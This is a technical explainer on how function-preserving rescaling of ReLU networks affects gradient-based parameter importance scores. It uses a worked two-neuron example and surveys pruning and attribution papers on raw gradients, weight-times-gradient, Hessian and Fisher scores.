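# Reparameterization and rescaling invariance of gradient-based parameter importance scores

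## What is a parameter importance score, and how can a network be rescaled without changing it?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one unit (a neuron) to the next; the rest are mainly biases, which shift those signals up or down. A parameter importance score is a number assigned to a parameter, or to a group such as all the weights of one neuron, to rank it by how much it matters to the network's output or errors. Many of these scores use gradients, because a computer can calculate the gradient for every parameter at once. However, the same function can usually be written with many different settings of the weights, and a score may differ between settings that compute the same function.

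The loss L is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The gradient is the list of derivatives of L with respect to each parameter. The entry for a weight w, written ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which L changes when w increases slightly and every other parameter stays fixed. If it equals 3, raising w by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003.

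A network with two hidden neurons and four weights is small enough to check by hand:

y = v₁·ReLU(u₁x) + v₂·ReLU(u₂x)

ReLU (the rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The u's are the neurons' incoming weights and the v's are their outgoing weights. If the input is x = 1, with u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3), the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, so y = 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. For a target of 4, the loss ½(y − 4)² is ½.

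The derivative of this loss with respect to y is y − 4 = 1, so the gradient for each weight equals the rate at which y changes with that weight. This rate is v₁ = 1 for u₁, and 2 for v₁, because v₁ multiplies a signal of 2. Likewise, it is 3 for u₂ and 1 for v₂. In the order (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂), the gradients are (1, 2, 3, 1).

### What people use the rankings for

Pruning, which dates to the late 1980s, removes parameters from a network to make it smaller and reduce the compute needed to run it. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) describes it as two steps, scoring every parameter and then removing those with the lowest scores. The scores can be compared within each layer or across the whole network. A network-wide comparison includes scores from layers whose weights may differ greatly in size.

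Researchers also use importance scores to find the part of a model that produces some behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between two ways of doing this in language models. Intervening on each component measures its causal effect but requires a separate run of the model per component. A gradient method covers all the components in a single backward pass, but it may miss the computations that cause the output. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) scores each individual parameter separately for Chinese, English and French, by multiplying the size of the weight by the gradient magnitudes that accumulate during fine-tuning on that language.

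Rankings also guide decisions about what to change. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) use one score to choose which layers to edit when changing a model's knowledge, which layers to update when making a model forget part of its training data, and which weights to keep at high precision when compressing the rest. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), on pruning and targeted editing of a small language model, ranks 250,880 neurons. That is too many to inspect by hand, so the order largely determines which ones get attention.

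### The main families of scores

The most direct way to find out what a parameter does is to set it to zero and measure what happens, which is ablation. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, define importance this way, as the squared change in loss when a parameter disappears. Taken literally, the definition requires one evaluation of the network per parameter, typically millions of them. Most of the cheaper scores therefore come from a Taylor expansion, which estimates the effect of removal from derivatives at the current weights:

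L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w·∂L/∂w + ½w²·∂²L/∂w²

The first term on the right contains the weight times the gradient. The second contains the curvature of the loss, which second-order scores use. The table defines the six families and gives their values for the small network above.

| Score | Definition for a weight w | u₁ | v₁ | u₂ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | absolute value of w | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
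| Raw gradient magnitude | absolute value of ∂L/∂w | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight-times-gradient | w·∂L/∂w | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second-order | ½w²·∂²L/∂w² | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Diagonal Fisher | average of (∂L/∂w)² over examples | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Ablation | L(w = 0) − L(w) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The rankings disagree, with v₂ first by magnitude but joint last by raw gradient. In the ablation row, removing the first neuron leaves the loss at ½ because the output falls from 5 to 3, and both values are equally far from the target. The first-order term alone predicts that the loss will fall by 2. The second-order term adds 2 back, and the sum is exactly right because this loss is a quadratic function of each weight taken singly. In real networks, the sum is not guaranteed to be exact.

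Several of these scores have more than one name. Tanaka and colleagues call weight-times-gradient synaptic saliency, and they allow any scalar function of the output in place of the loss. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, take the absolute value of the product, divide it by the sum of the absolute values over all weights, and call the result connection sensitivity. Molchanov and colleagues square the product, and Datta and colleagues negate it. When weights are scored individually, the absolute and squared versions rank them in the same order, but a signed version can rank them differently because it puts large negative and large positive values at opposite ends.

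*Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) lists a method that scores a parameter by its average raw gradient, without multiplying by the weight. The second-order score in the table uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. Another version divides w² by twice the matching diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. The Fisher score averages squared gradients when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. Squared error is such a loss under Gaussian noise, up to a constant. The table applies the Fisher score to one example with its actual target, a variant known as the empirical Fisher.

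### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

For any positive number c,

ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z).

For positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), because both sides equal cz when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The rule fails for negative c. For example, if c = −1 and z = 2, the left side is ReLU(−2) = 0, while the right side is −ReLU(2) = −2.

We can therefore rescale a neuron without affecting the rest of the network. If we multiply its incoming weights by c, its output becomes c times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by c then gives the next layer the same input as before. In the small network, rescaling the first neuron by 10 changes u₁ from 2 to 20 and v₁ from 1 to 0.1. At x = 1, the neuron now outputs 20 and contributes 0.1·20 = 2, as before, so y is still 2 + 3 = 5. The same holds for any other x, because the first neuron still contributes 2x for every positive input and nothing for every negative one.

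A neuron's bias has to be scaled by the same factor as its incoming weights. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x − 1), which is 1 at x = 1. Multiplying only the weight by 10 and dividing the output by 10 changes this value to ReLU(20 − 1)/10 = 1.9. Multiplying the bias by 10 as well keeps it at ReLU(20 − 10)/10 = 1. The neuron's output is positive only above x = ½, and this threshold stays the same only if the weight and bias are scaled equally. Biases in the next layer do not change, since they belong to other neurons.

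Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, state the rule for a network of any depth. The rule assigns each hidden neuron q its own positive factor λ_q, and each input and output unit the factor 1. It multiplies the weight from neuron p to neuron q by λ_q/λ_p, and the bias of q by λ_q. The rescaled network computes the same output as the original for every input. A weight between two hidden layers is multiplied by λ_q because it enters q and divided by λ_p because it leaves p. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give the same rule for ReLU neurons connected in any pattern without loops, even if they are not arranged in layers.

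The weight settings that can be reached from a network in this way form its orbit, which *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the "ReLU scale orbit". For the small network, the orbit consists of every setting (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) = (2a, 1/a, b, 3/b) with a and b positive. This is a two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of weights. Each weight takes every positive value somewhere on the surface, while the products u₁v₁ = 2 and u₂v₂ = 3 stay constant. A larger network has one free factor like a or b for each hidden neuron, so it can have hundreds of thousands of them.

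Whether the same rescaling works in other networks depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step that ReLU performs here. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the common cases. Networks with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, can be rescaled in the same way. With a power function of degree k, multiplying the incoming weights by c requires dividing the outgoing weights by cᵏ rather than c. With the S-shaped function tanh, the only change allowed is to flip the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights. Other parts of modern networks allow other changes that preserve the network's function. Normalization layers allow the incoming weights to be scaled without adjusting the outgoing ones, and attention layers allow basis mixing, in which whole sets of internal coordinates are combined.

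In almost any network, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the sum that the next layer receives unchanged. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a permutation as relabeling the coordinates on which rescaling acts. For example, rescaling neuron 1 by 10 and then swapping it with neuron 2 gives the same network as swapping them first and then rescaling neuron 2 by 10.

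### Symmetries and changes of coordinates

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes two situations that the word "reparameterization" covers. One is a symmetry, a transformation T that moves a network to another point in the same parameter space without changing the value of the loss function L, so L(T(θ)) = L(θ), where θ is the full list of parameters. The rescaled network above is an example. The same program can run the original or rescaled weights, and the file doesn't indicate that either version is the standard one.

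A change of coordinates describes the same point with different numbers. For example, one can store the logarithm of a positive weight instead of the weight, or store the length and direction of a weight vector separately, as the training technique called weight normalization does. The old and new coordinates have separate parameter spaces and loss functions. If the new coordinates are ψ = φ(θ), the new loss is L̂(ψ) = L(φ⁻¹(ψ)), and a program written for θ gives wrong answers if it reads ψ instead.

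Derivatives follow the chain rule under both a symmetry and a change of coordinates, so the literature often treats the two as the same. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, calls a transformation a change of coordinates even when it stays within one parameter space, which makes it a symmetry in the terms of Kristiadi and colleagues. The distinction still matters when comparing scores. Under a symmetry, the old and new networks have matching weights and neurons, so it makes sense to compare their scores one by one. After a general change of coordinates, there may be no such match, because each new coordinate can combine several old weights and so no longer corresponds to any one of them.

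### What invariance requires of a score

A score is invariant if corresponding parts get the same value in every member of the orbit. Let s_i(θ) be the score of part i, and let π(i) be its position after the transformation T. Invariance means s_π(i)(T(θ)) = s_i(θ) for every part and every allowed T.

Rescaling keeps the neurons in the same order, so matching each weight to its counterpart is trivial. Permutation shows why the definition needs this matching. After the two neurons in the small network are swapped, the weights are u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), and weight-times-gradient changes from (2, 2, 3, 3) to (3, 3, 2, 2). The score at every position has changed, but each neuron's weights have the same scores as before. Kim therefore asks for agreement only "after correcting known label permutations and coordinate transports".

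The matching is not always one to one. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) builds equivalent networks by duplicating a hidden neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or by inserting neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. After a duplication, one old neuron corresponds to two new ones, and it is unclear whether each copy should keep the old score or take half of it. Both changes add parameters, so they lie outside the orbits considered here, where the parts always match one to one.

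The demand for invariance began outside work on importance scores. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the rescaling rule to challenge the idea that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat region of the loss. They proved that rescaling can make one common measure of sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, arbitrarily large without changing the function. Rouchouse and colleagues object similarly to certain guarantees on a network's performance on new data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) concludes more generally that these degrees of freedom are superfluous and ideally should not affect the tools of analysis. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, makes it a basic requirement that methods that simplify a network by replacing some of its neurons produce the same simplification for functionally identical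 ReLU networks.

The argument is strong when a score is meant to describe the function the network computes, but weaker when it is meant to describe the stored weights. For example, rounding every weight to the same fixed grid damages some members of an orbit more than others, so a score meant to predict that damage should vary across the orbit.

Many applications also need less than full invariance. Pruning uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by the same constant would not change which parameters are pruned. Rescaling, however, need not multiply every score by the same constant, because each hidden neuron has its own scaling factor.

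## Why does raw gradient magnitude change when the function does not?

Rescaling the first neuron of the small network by 10 gives u₁ = 20 and v₁ = 0.1. Since the output is still 5, the gradient for each weight is again the rate at which y changes with that weight. This rate is now v₁ = 0.1 for u₁, and 20 for v₁ because v₁ multiplies a signal of 20. The second neuron's gradients stay at 3 and 1.

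The raw gradients for (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) have changed from (1, 2, 3, 1) to (0.1, 20, 3, 1). The largest gradient is now that of v₁ instead of u₂, and u₁, which was tied with v₂ for the smallest, now has the smallest alone.

### The transformation rule

Rescaling a weight is like changing its units. Adding 0.01 to the rescaled u₁ has the same effect on the network as adding 0.001 to the original u₁, so the loss changes a tenth as much per unit of the rescaled weight.

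To get the general rule, write the rescaling as θ' = Dθ, where D is a diagonal matrix holding one positive factor per parameter. In the example the factors are 10, 0.1, 1 and 1. Rescaling preserves the loss at every setting of the weights:

L(Dθ) = L(θ) for every θ.

Now differentiate both sides with respect to θ. The chain rule brings out a factor of D on the left, which gives D·∇L(θ') = ∇L(θ), where ∇L is the full list of gradients. Therefore

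∇L(θ') = D⁻¹∇L(θ).

When a rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, each parameter's gradient is divided by the number that multiplies the parameter. Dinh and colleagues derived this for rescaling whole layers. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, proves it for a single ReLU neuron at any depth and for any differentiable loss. If the neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by c and its outgoing weights are divided by c, the gradients of the incoming weights and bias are divided by c, the gradients of the outgoing weights are multiplied by c, and every other gradient in the network stays the same. If hidden neurons p and q are rescaled by λ_p and λ_q, the weight from p to q is multiplied by λ_q/λ_p and its gradient by λ_p/λ_q.

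The derivation assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, violates this assumption. Suppose the loss includes a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, which adds 0.1·w to each gradient. The gradient for u₁ is then 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 before rescaling and 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 after it, whereas the rule would give 0.12. Rescaling changes the penalty, so the total loss no longer has the symmetry. Wang's statement also excludes networks with normalization layers, as well as points where a ReLU's input is exactly zero and its derivative does not exist.

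Symmetries that stretch or mix the coordinates change raw gradient magnitudes. With a power activation of degree k, for example, the outgoing gradients grow by cᵏ instead of c. The sign flips of a tanh network, which Zhao and colleagues catalogue, correspond to factors of −1 in D, however, so they reverse the signs of some gradients but do not change any magnitudes. Swapping two neurons simply swaps their gradients along with their weights.

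### How far one component's score can move

Pruning often removes whole components, so a common raw score is the norm of the gradient over all of a component's weights. Kim calculates how much this score can change for a component with two paired blocks of weights, A and B, when dividing A by c and multiplying B by c preserves the function. In a ReLU neuron, B is the incoming block and A is the outgoing one. An attention head, the part of a transformer language model that determines how strongly each word draws on the others, has the same structure. Its query and key weights affect its attention scores only through their product, so dividing one by c and multiplying the other by c leaves those scores unchanged.

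Let a and b be the squared norms of the gradients for A and B before rescaling. By the transformation rule, the first gradient grows by c and the second shrinks by c, so the squared joint norm is

S(c)² = ac² + b/c².

Subtracting 2√(ab) from the right-hand side leaves (√a·c − √b/c)², which is never negative. The minimum of S² is therefore 2√(ab), reached at c² = √(b/a), where the two blocks contribute equally. S² has no maximum, because ac² grows without limit as c increases and b/c² does so as c approaches zero. Since S changes continuously with c, it takes every value from its minimum upwards.

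For the first neuron of the small network, a = 4 and b = 1, so S² = 4c² + 1/c². This is 5 before rescaling and 400.01 after rescaling by c = 10, and its minimum is 4. For the second neuron, a = 1 and b = 9, so S² starts at 10 and has a minimum of 6.

### Any ranking of components is reachable

If a network has several components that can each take their own scale, the result for one component leads to a stronger one. Kim proves that for any ranking of the components, some network in the same orbit has exactly that ranking by raw gradient norm. The proof is a recipe:

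1. Find the minimum score of each component, √(2√(ab)), and pick a number T larger than all of them.
2. Write down the desired ranking from lowest to highest, and give the components the target scores T + ε, T + 2ε and so on, for any positive ε.
3. For each component, solve S(c) = t, where t is its target. This is a quadratic equation in c², with the positive solution c² = (t² + √(t⁴ − 4ab))/(2a). The square root is real because t exceeds the component's minimum.
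4. Apply all the scales at once. Rescaling one component does not alter the gradients of the others, so each lands on its target, and the function stays the same throughout.

In the small network, the second neuron ranks above the first because its squared score is 10 and the first neuron's is 5. We can reverse the order by raising the first neuron's squared score to 16.25 and leaving the second neuron unchanged. The formula gives c² = (16.25 + 15.75)/8 = 4, so c = 2, and we reach that score by doubling u₁ and halving v₁.

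It follows that any chosen set of k components can be the top k, or the bottom k that a pruning method would delete.

Kim requires both blocks of every component to have nonzero gradients. The argument would still hold if one block's gradient were zero, because the score could then take any positive value. It fails if both gradients are zero, because the component then scores zero everywhere in the orbit. This happens with a neuron that outputs zero on every example.

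The components must also be separately scalable. Ordinary attention heads and neurons in the same hidden layer meet this condition. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and therefore one scale, so the theorem guarantees that rescaling can reorder the groups, but not necessarily the heads within them. Neurons in adjacent layers share weights, so their joint scores are not independent. However, if each neuron's score uses only its incoming weights, setting the scales layer by layer from the input can still produce any ranking, because a neuron's own factor divides its whole incoming gradient.

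The theorem does not extend to individual weights. In the small network, rescaling keeps the product of the first neuron's two gradients at 1·2 = 2 and that of the second neuron's at 3·1 = 3. Ranking both of the first neuron's weights above both of the second's would require the first product to be larger, so no rescaling can produce that ranking. Rescaling also multiplies the gradients of all weights from the network's inputs into one neuron by the same factor, so the order of those weights does not change.

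Kim applied the construction to DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Using gradients from 128 validation examples, Kim solved for the query and key scales that would reverse the raw ranking of the 12 attention heads in one layer. The scales ranged from 0.159 to 4.53. Rescaling reversed the ranking exactly and changed no predictions. The largest difference in any output score was 7.63 × 10⁻⁶, which is rounding error. Kim chose both the layer and the scales to get this result, so it shows that moderate factors can completely reverse a ranking, but not how often such changes occur. The audits discussed later address their frequency.

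Scores that don't use gradients can have the same weakness. Some methods rank neurons by the variance of their outputs, and Asiaee notes that multiplying a neuron's output by c multiplies its variance by c². Since c² can be any positive number, rescaling can put the neurons with nonzero variance in any order.

### Squared gradients and curvature

Because the diagonal Fisher score uses squared gradients, rescaling a parameter by c divides its score by c². In the small network, the scores change from (1, 4, 9, 1) to (0.01, 400, 9, 1). After the rescaling, the raw gradient magnitude of v₁ is about 7 times that of u₂, and its Fisher score is about 44 times as large.

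The rule for the Hessian follows from differentiating the symmetry once more:

H' = D⁻¹HD⁻¹.

Each diagonal entry again shrinks by a factor of c², so a score that uses these entries directly shrinks by the same factor. In this example, the entries happen to equal the Fisher values because the output error is exactly 1. The second-order score defined earlier also contains a factor of w², so it does not shrink in the same way.

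Approximating the Hessian does not avoid this problem. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* derives the same rule for the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute that needs only first derivatives of the network's outputs. The paper then examines a standard method for estimating the uncertainty of a network's predictions, which combines this curvature with a penalty on large weights. Even for a single ReLU neuron, the method selects a different penalty strength at each point of the orbit, so it gives different uncertainties for the same function.

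Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling can inflate the curvature of the loss in many directions at once. At a minimum of the loss in a network with several hidden layers, it can push at least r − n eigenvalues of the Hessian above any chosen bound, where r is the rank of the Hessian and n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

Dinh and colleagues find that, away from a minimum, a nonlinear change of coordinates also adds a term to the Hessian that is proportional to the gradient. For instance, if a program stores s = log w instead of a positive weight w, the second derivative with respect to s is w²·∂²L/∂w² + w·∂L/∂w. The added term can be negative, so a weight may have positive curvature in one coordinate system and negative curvature in another.

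Fisher information is invariant to rescaling when the full matrix F is used to measure distance. To second order, a small step δ in the weights changes the network's predictions by an amount proportional to δᵀFδ. If rescaling multiplies the weights by a diagonal matrix D, the matching step is Dδ and the Fisher matrix becomes D⁻¹FD⁻¹, so the two changes cancel. A single diagonal entry used as an importance score is not invariant, because rescaling divides it by the square of its weight's scaling factor.

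Practical estimates can also lose some of the invariance to rescaling. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes a measure of sharpness based on the Fisher matrix and tests it under a function-preserving rescaling of layers. The measure was far more stable than ordinary Hessian sharpness but still drifted, which the paper attributes to using a diagonal estimate instead of the true matrix.

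### Gradient norms of individual examples

Some methods compare training examples instead of parameters, using the norm of each example's gradient. The same matrix D⁻¹ multiplies every example's gradient, but it changes their norms by different factors because the gradients are distributed differently over the weights. Suppose one example's gradient has norm 3 on a neuron's incoming weights and 1 on its outgoing weights, while another's has norms 1 and 2. The joint norms are 3.2 and 2.2. Rescaling the neuron by 10 changes them to about 10 and 20, which reverses the order of the two examples.

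This matters for differentially private training, which clips, or scales down, each example's gradient if its norm exceeds a threshold. Clipping limits how much any one person's data can influence the model. Kim set the threshold at the median norm in the original network and then rescaled the attention heads. Across 66 tests on individual layers of language classifiers, the decision to clip or not changed for a median of 20.8% of examples, with a range of 6.25% to 50%. The rate would be 50% if every norm rose above the old median.

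### Why input gradients do not change

The derivative of the output with respect to the input depends only on the function, so two networks that give the same output for every x also have the same input derivative. In the small network, this derivative is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = 2 + 3 = 5 at any positive x, before and after rescaling. As Kim points out, rescaling therefore does not affect attribution methods that explain a prediction through input gradients, such as by highlighting the pixels that affected it most.

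Input gradients still depend on how the input is represented. Dinh and colleagues observe that preprocessing the data (for example, standardizing each feature) changes the gradients' relative sizes. However, two members of an orbit receive the same input in the same units, while each has its own internal scale.

Starting at the first hidden layer, rescaling can change the gradient even though the function stays the same. The derivative of the loss with respect to the first neuron's output equals v₁, which falls from 1 to 0.1 when the neuron is rescaled.

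### What a raw gradient measures

The derivatives are correct in both versions of the network. A raw gradient is the change in loss per unit change in the stored parameter, for a very small step. One unit is half the value of the original u₁ but only a twentieth of the value of the rescaled u₁. Ranking parameters by raw gradient magnitude orders them by how much the loss would change if we added the same tiny amount to each.

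Gradient descent depends on raw gradient magnitude, so the rescaled network trains differently. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step subtracts 0.01 times the gradient from each weight. In the original network, this lowers the output from 5 to about 4.85 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.36. In the rescaled network, a step with the same learning rate moves v₁ from 0.1 to −0.1. The output drops to 0.90, well past the target of 4, and the loss rises to 4.8.

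Such differences can persist to the end of training. Wang studied eight ReLU neurons that start with identical contributions to the output and are trained to imitate a single target neuron. When all eight had the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights, they contributed equally after training. When one neuron had a sufficiently large outgoing weight relative to its incoming ones, and the other seven had the opposite imbalance, that neuron learned the whole function and the others' contributions vanished. Both trained networks computed the same function. The initial raw gradients therefore contained information about which neurons would become important that was missing from the initial function.

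This sensitivity to rescaling depends on the training rule as well as the network. *Path-SGD* (2015) introduced an update rule under which two networks that start as rescaled versions of each other remain so after each step.

Kristiadi and colleagues describe the issue geometrically. A list of derivatives is a covector, which maps a displacement of the parameters to a change in loss. The product of the derivatives and the displacement does not depend on the coordinates. In the small network, a displacement of 0.2 in the original u₁ corresponds to one of 2 in the rescaled u₁, and the predicted change in loss is 1·0.2 = 0.1·2 = 0.2 in both cases. Measuring the size of the gradient requires a metric, a rule that assigns a length to a step in each parameter. Researchers usually treat one unit of every stored parameter as equally long, and most do so without stating it. The gradient's length would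 stay the same if the metric were transformed along with the weights, but raw gradient scores use the same metric for every member of the orbit, so they can change.

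## Why does multiplying by the weight cancel the scale?

When rescaling multiplies a weight by λ, it divides the weight's gradient by λ, so their product stays the same:

(λw)·(1/λ)(∂L/∂w) = w·∂L/∂w.

When we rescale the first neuron of the small network by 10, weight times gradient stays at 2 for both u₁ (20·0.1) and v₁ (0.1·20).

The cancellation works for any function-preserving change that multiplies each parameter by a nonzero constant, even if the constants differ between parameters. With a power activation, the incoming and outgoing factors differ in size, but each still cancels with the inverse factor in its weight's gradient. When a tanh neuron's weights change sign, so do their gradients, and the products keep their signs. Weight decay again breaks the cancellation, because it adds a multiple of w² to the product.

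Early pruning researchers put the weight into the score because they wanted to estimate, with little computation, what happens when part of a network is removed. They were not looking for invariance.

### Gates and masks

Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a neuron as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training set for every neuron. To avoid that cost, they imagined a gate α on each neuron, which multiplies the signal the neuron sends. The neuron works normally at α = 1 and has no influence at α = 0. They then replaced the difference between the two settings with the slope of the error at α = 1:

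E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α.

Backpropagation computes this slope for every neuron at once, without moving any gates. The paper ends by noting that the same procedure could work on individual connections, and that Yann Le Cun had independently developed something similar.

SNIP applies this idea to weights. Lee and colleagues multiply each weight w_j by a mask value c_j, which is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent. They then let c_j vary continuously and differentiate the loss at c_j = 1. By the chain rule,

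∂L/∂c_j = w_j·∂L/∂w_j.

The mask derivative measures the response to a proportional change in the weight, while the ordinary gradient measures the response to an additive change. Increasing u₁ by 1% adds 0.02 to the original weight and 0.2 to the rescaled one, and the output rises by 0.02 in both cases.

The two methods treat signs differently. Mozer and Smolensky remove the neuron with the lowest relevance, so a neuron whose removal should reduce the error goes first. Lee and colleagues take absolute values and keep the connections with the most influence in either direction. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the SNIP version to extract circuits, the parts of an image network that produce a particular feature.

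The mask also gives a more general proof of invariance. Masking and rescaling both multiply the weights entry by entry, so their order does not matter. If D is a function-preserving rescaling and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, then

L(c ⊙ Dw) = L(D(c ⊙ w)) = L(c ⊙ w).

The original and rescaled networks therefore have the same loss at every setting of the mask, including fractional ones, so any score that depends only on the loss as a function of the mask is invariant. Weight-times-gradient is such a score because it is the slope of this function at c = 1. Ablation is also invariant because it compares the loss at c = 1 and c = 0.

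### Logarithmic coordinates

For a positive weight w, let s = log w. Since w = eˢ, the derivative of the loss L with respect to s is w·∂L/∂w. Weight-times-gradient is therefore the raw gradient for a network that stores the logarithms of its weights.

Multiplying w by 10 adds log 10, or about 2.3, to its logarithm s. In the small network, rescaling moves log u₁ from 0.69 to 3.00 and log v₁ from 0 to −2.30. Adding a constant to a coordinate does not stretch it, so the slope of the loss with respect to each logarithm is still 2 at the corresponding point.

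The same argument works for a negative weight, using log|w|. A weight of exactly zero has no logarithm, but rescaling leaves it at zero, so its score stays zero. This score is correct for removal, since removing a weight that is already zero changes nothing. It is a poor guide to which missing connections are worth adding, because they all score zero however large their gradients are.

### A gradient needs a displacement

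Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w. To first order, the loss changes by the gradient times this change, or −w·∂L/∂w. For u₁, this is 1·(−2) = −2 in the original network and 0.1·(−20) = −2 in the rescaled one.

The general principle, which follows from the gradient being a covector, is that it gives a coordinate-free number only when paired with a displacement that describes the same change to the network in both versions:

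(D⁻¹g)·(Dδ) = g·δ,

where g is the gradient, δ the displacement in the original weights and D the rescaling. Removal satisfies this condition because zero stays at zero under rescaling. A 1% increase in a weight also satisfies it. So does the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, provided that the same factors rescale both sets of weights.

The effects of other displacements depend on the scale. Adding 0.01 to every stored weight has a different effect in each member of the orbit, and so does replacing a weight with its layer's average, because that average mixes weights with different scaling factors. A gradient descent step is −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. Multiplying a parameter's step by its gradient gives a predicted loss reduction of η(∂L/∂w)². A squared-gradient score therefore measures how much a small training step on that parameter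 would lower the loss, which depends on the parameter's scale.

For large displacements, the principle is exact only under linear coordinate changes such as rescaling. In logarithmic coordinates, removing a weight means moving its coordinate to minus infinity, so no finite displacement represents the removal. Weight times gradient still gives the effect of a small proportional change, but using it to estimate the effect of removal depends on following a straight line in the original weights.

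### Second-order scores

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, start from the Taylor expansion of the loss but discard its first-order term. They assume that training has reached a local minimum, where every gradient is zero. They also ignore the interactions between parameters and all terms above second order. What remains is the second-order score defined earlier,

½h_ii·w_i²,

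where h_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, prove that this score is rescaling-invariant, after failing to find a published proof. Multiplying w_i by λ_i divides h_ii by λ_i², as the transformation rule for the Hessian requires. Therefore

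½(h_ii/λ_i²)(λ_i·w_i)² = ½h_ii·w_i².

For u₁, the calculation is ½·1·2² = 2 before rescaling and ½·0.01·20² = 2 after it. The proof holds whether or not the network is at a minimum, but it relies on the exact Hessian, and common approximations can lose the invariance.

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, keep the interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes one weight and adjusts all the others to limit the damage. The predicted increase in loss for removing weight q is

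w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq).

Rescaling turns the Hessian H into D⁻¹HD⁻¹, so it turns the inverse into DH⁻¹D. Rescaling multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the score by λ_q², so the score is invariant.

The adjustment to the other weights also transforms correctly. In the original network it is

δ = −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq)·H⁻¹e_q,

where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. Substituting the rescaled quantities gives Dδ. If two networks start as rescaled copies and lose the same weight, they remain rescaled copies after the adjustment. In practice, Hassibi and Stork add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make the Hessian invertible, which costs the computed score its exact invariance.

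In arguing for SNIP, Lee and colleagues object that magnitude and Hessian-based criteria both depend on the scale of the weights. Under function-preserving rescaling, this is true of magnitude but not of the two Hessian scores they list, which were just shown to be invariant. Their objection is stronger when the change of scale also changes the function. However, SNIP is also sensitive to that kind of change, and they recommend an initialization that keeps the signal's variance the same from layer to layer.

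The diagonal Fisher score becomes invariant in the same way if it is multiplied by the squared weight. For each example, let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to w_i. Then

w_i²·average(g_i²) = average((w_i·g_i)²),

which is the average squared weight-times-gradient. For the first neuron, both weights score 4 before and after rescaling. Squaring before averaging also prevents examples from cancelling. If two examples give products of 2 and −2, their average is 0 but their average square is 4.

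### Activations and paths from zero

The scale also cancels for activations, because rescaling a neuron by c multiplies its output a by c and divides ∂L/∂a by c, so a·∂L/∂a does not change. Kim notes that this kind of rescaling cancels in both weight-gradient and activation-gradient products. For the first neuron, activation-times-gradient is 2·1 = 2 in the original network and 20·0.1 = 2 in the rescaled one. This product equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate that Mozer and Smolensky placed on the neuron, and their relevance measure is the negative of that derivative.

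All these estimates use derivatives at the current weights. Integrated gradients, a technique best known for explaining predictions through input features, averages the gradient along a path instead. Applied to parameters, with a straight path from all-zero weights to the current ones, it gives each weight the score

w_i·∫₀¹ ∂_iL(tw) dt,

where t goes from 0 to 1 and ∂_iL(tw) is the derivative for weight i when every weight has been multiplied by t.

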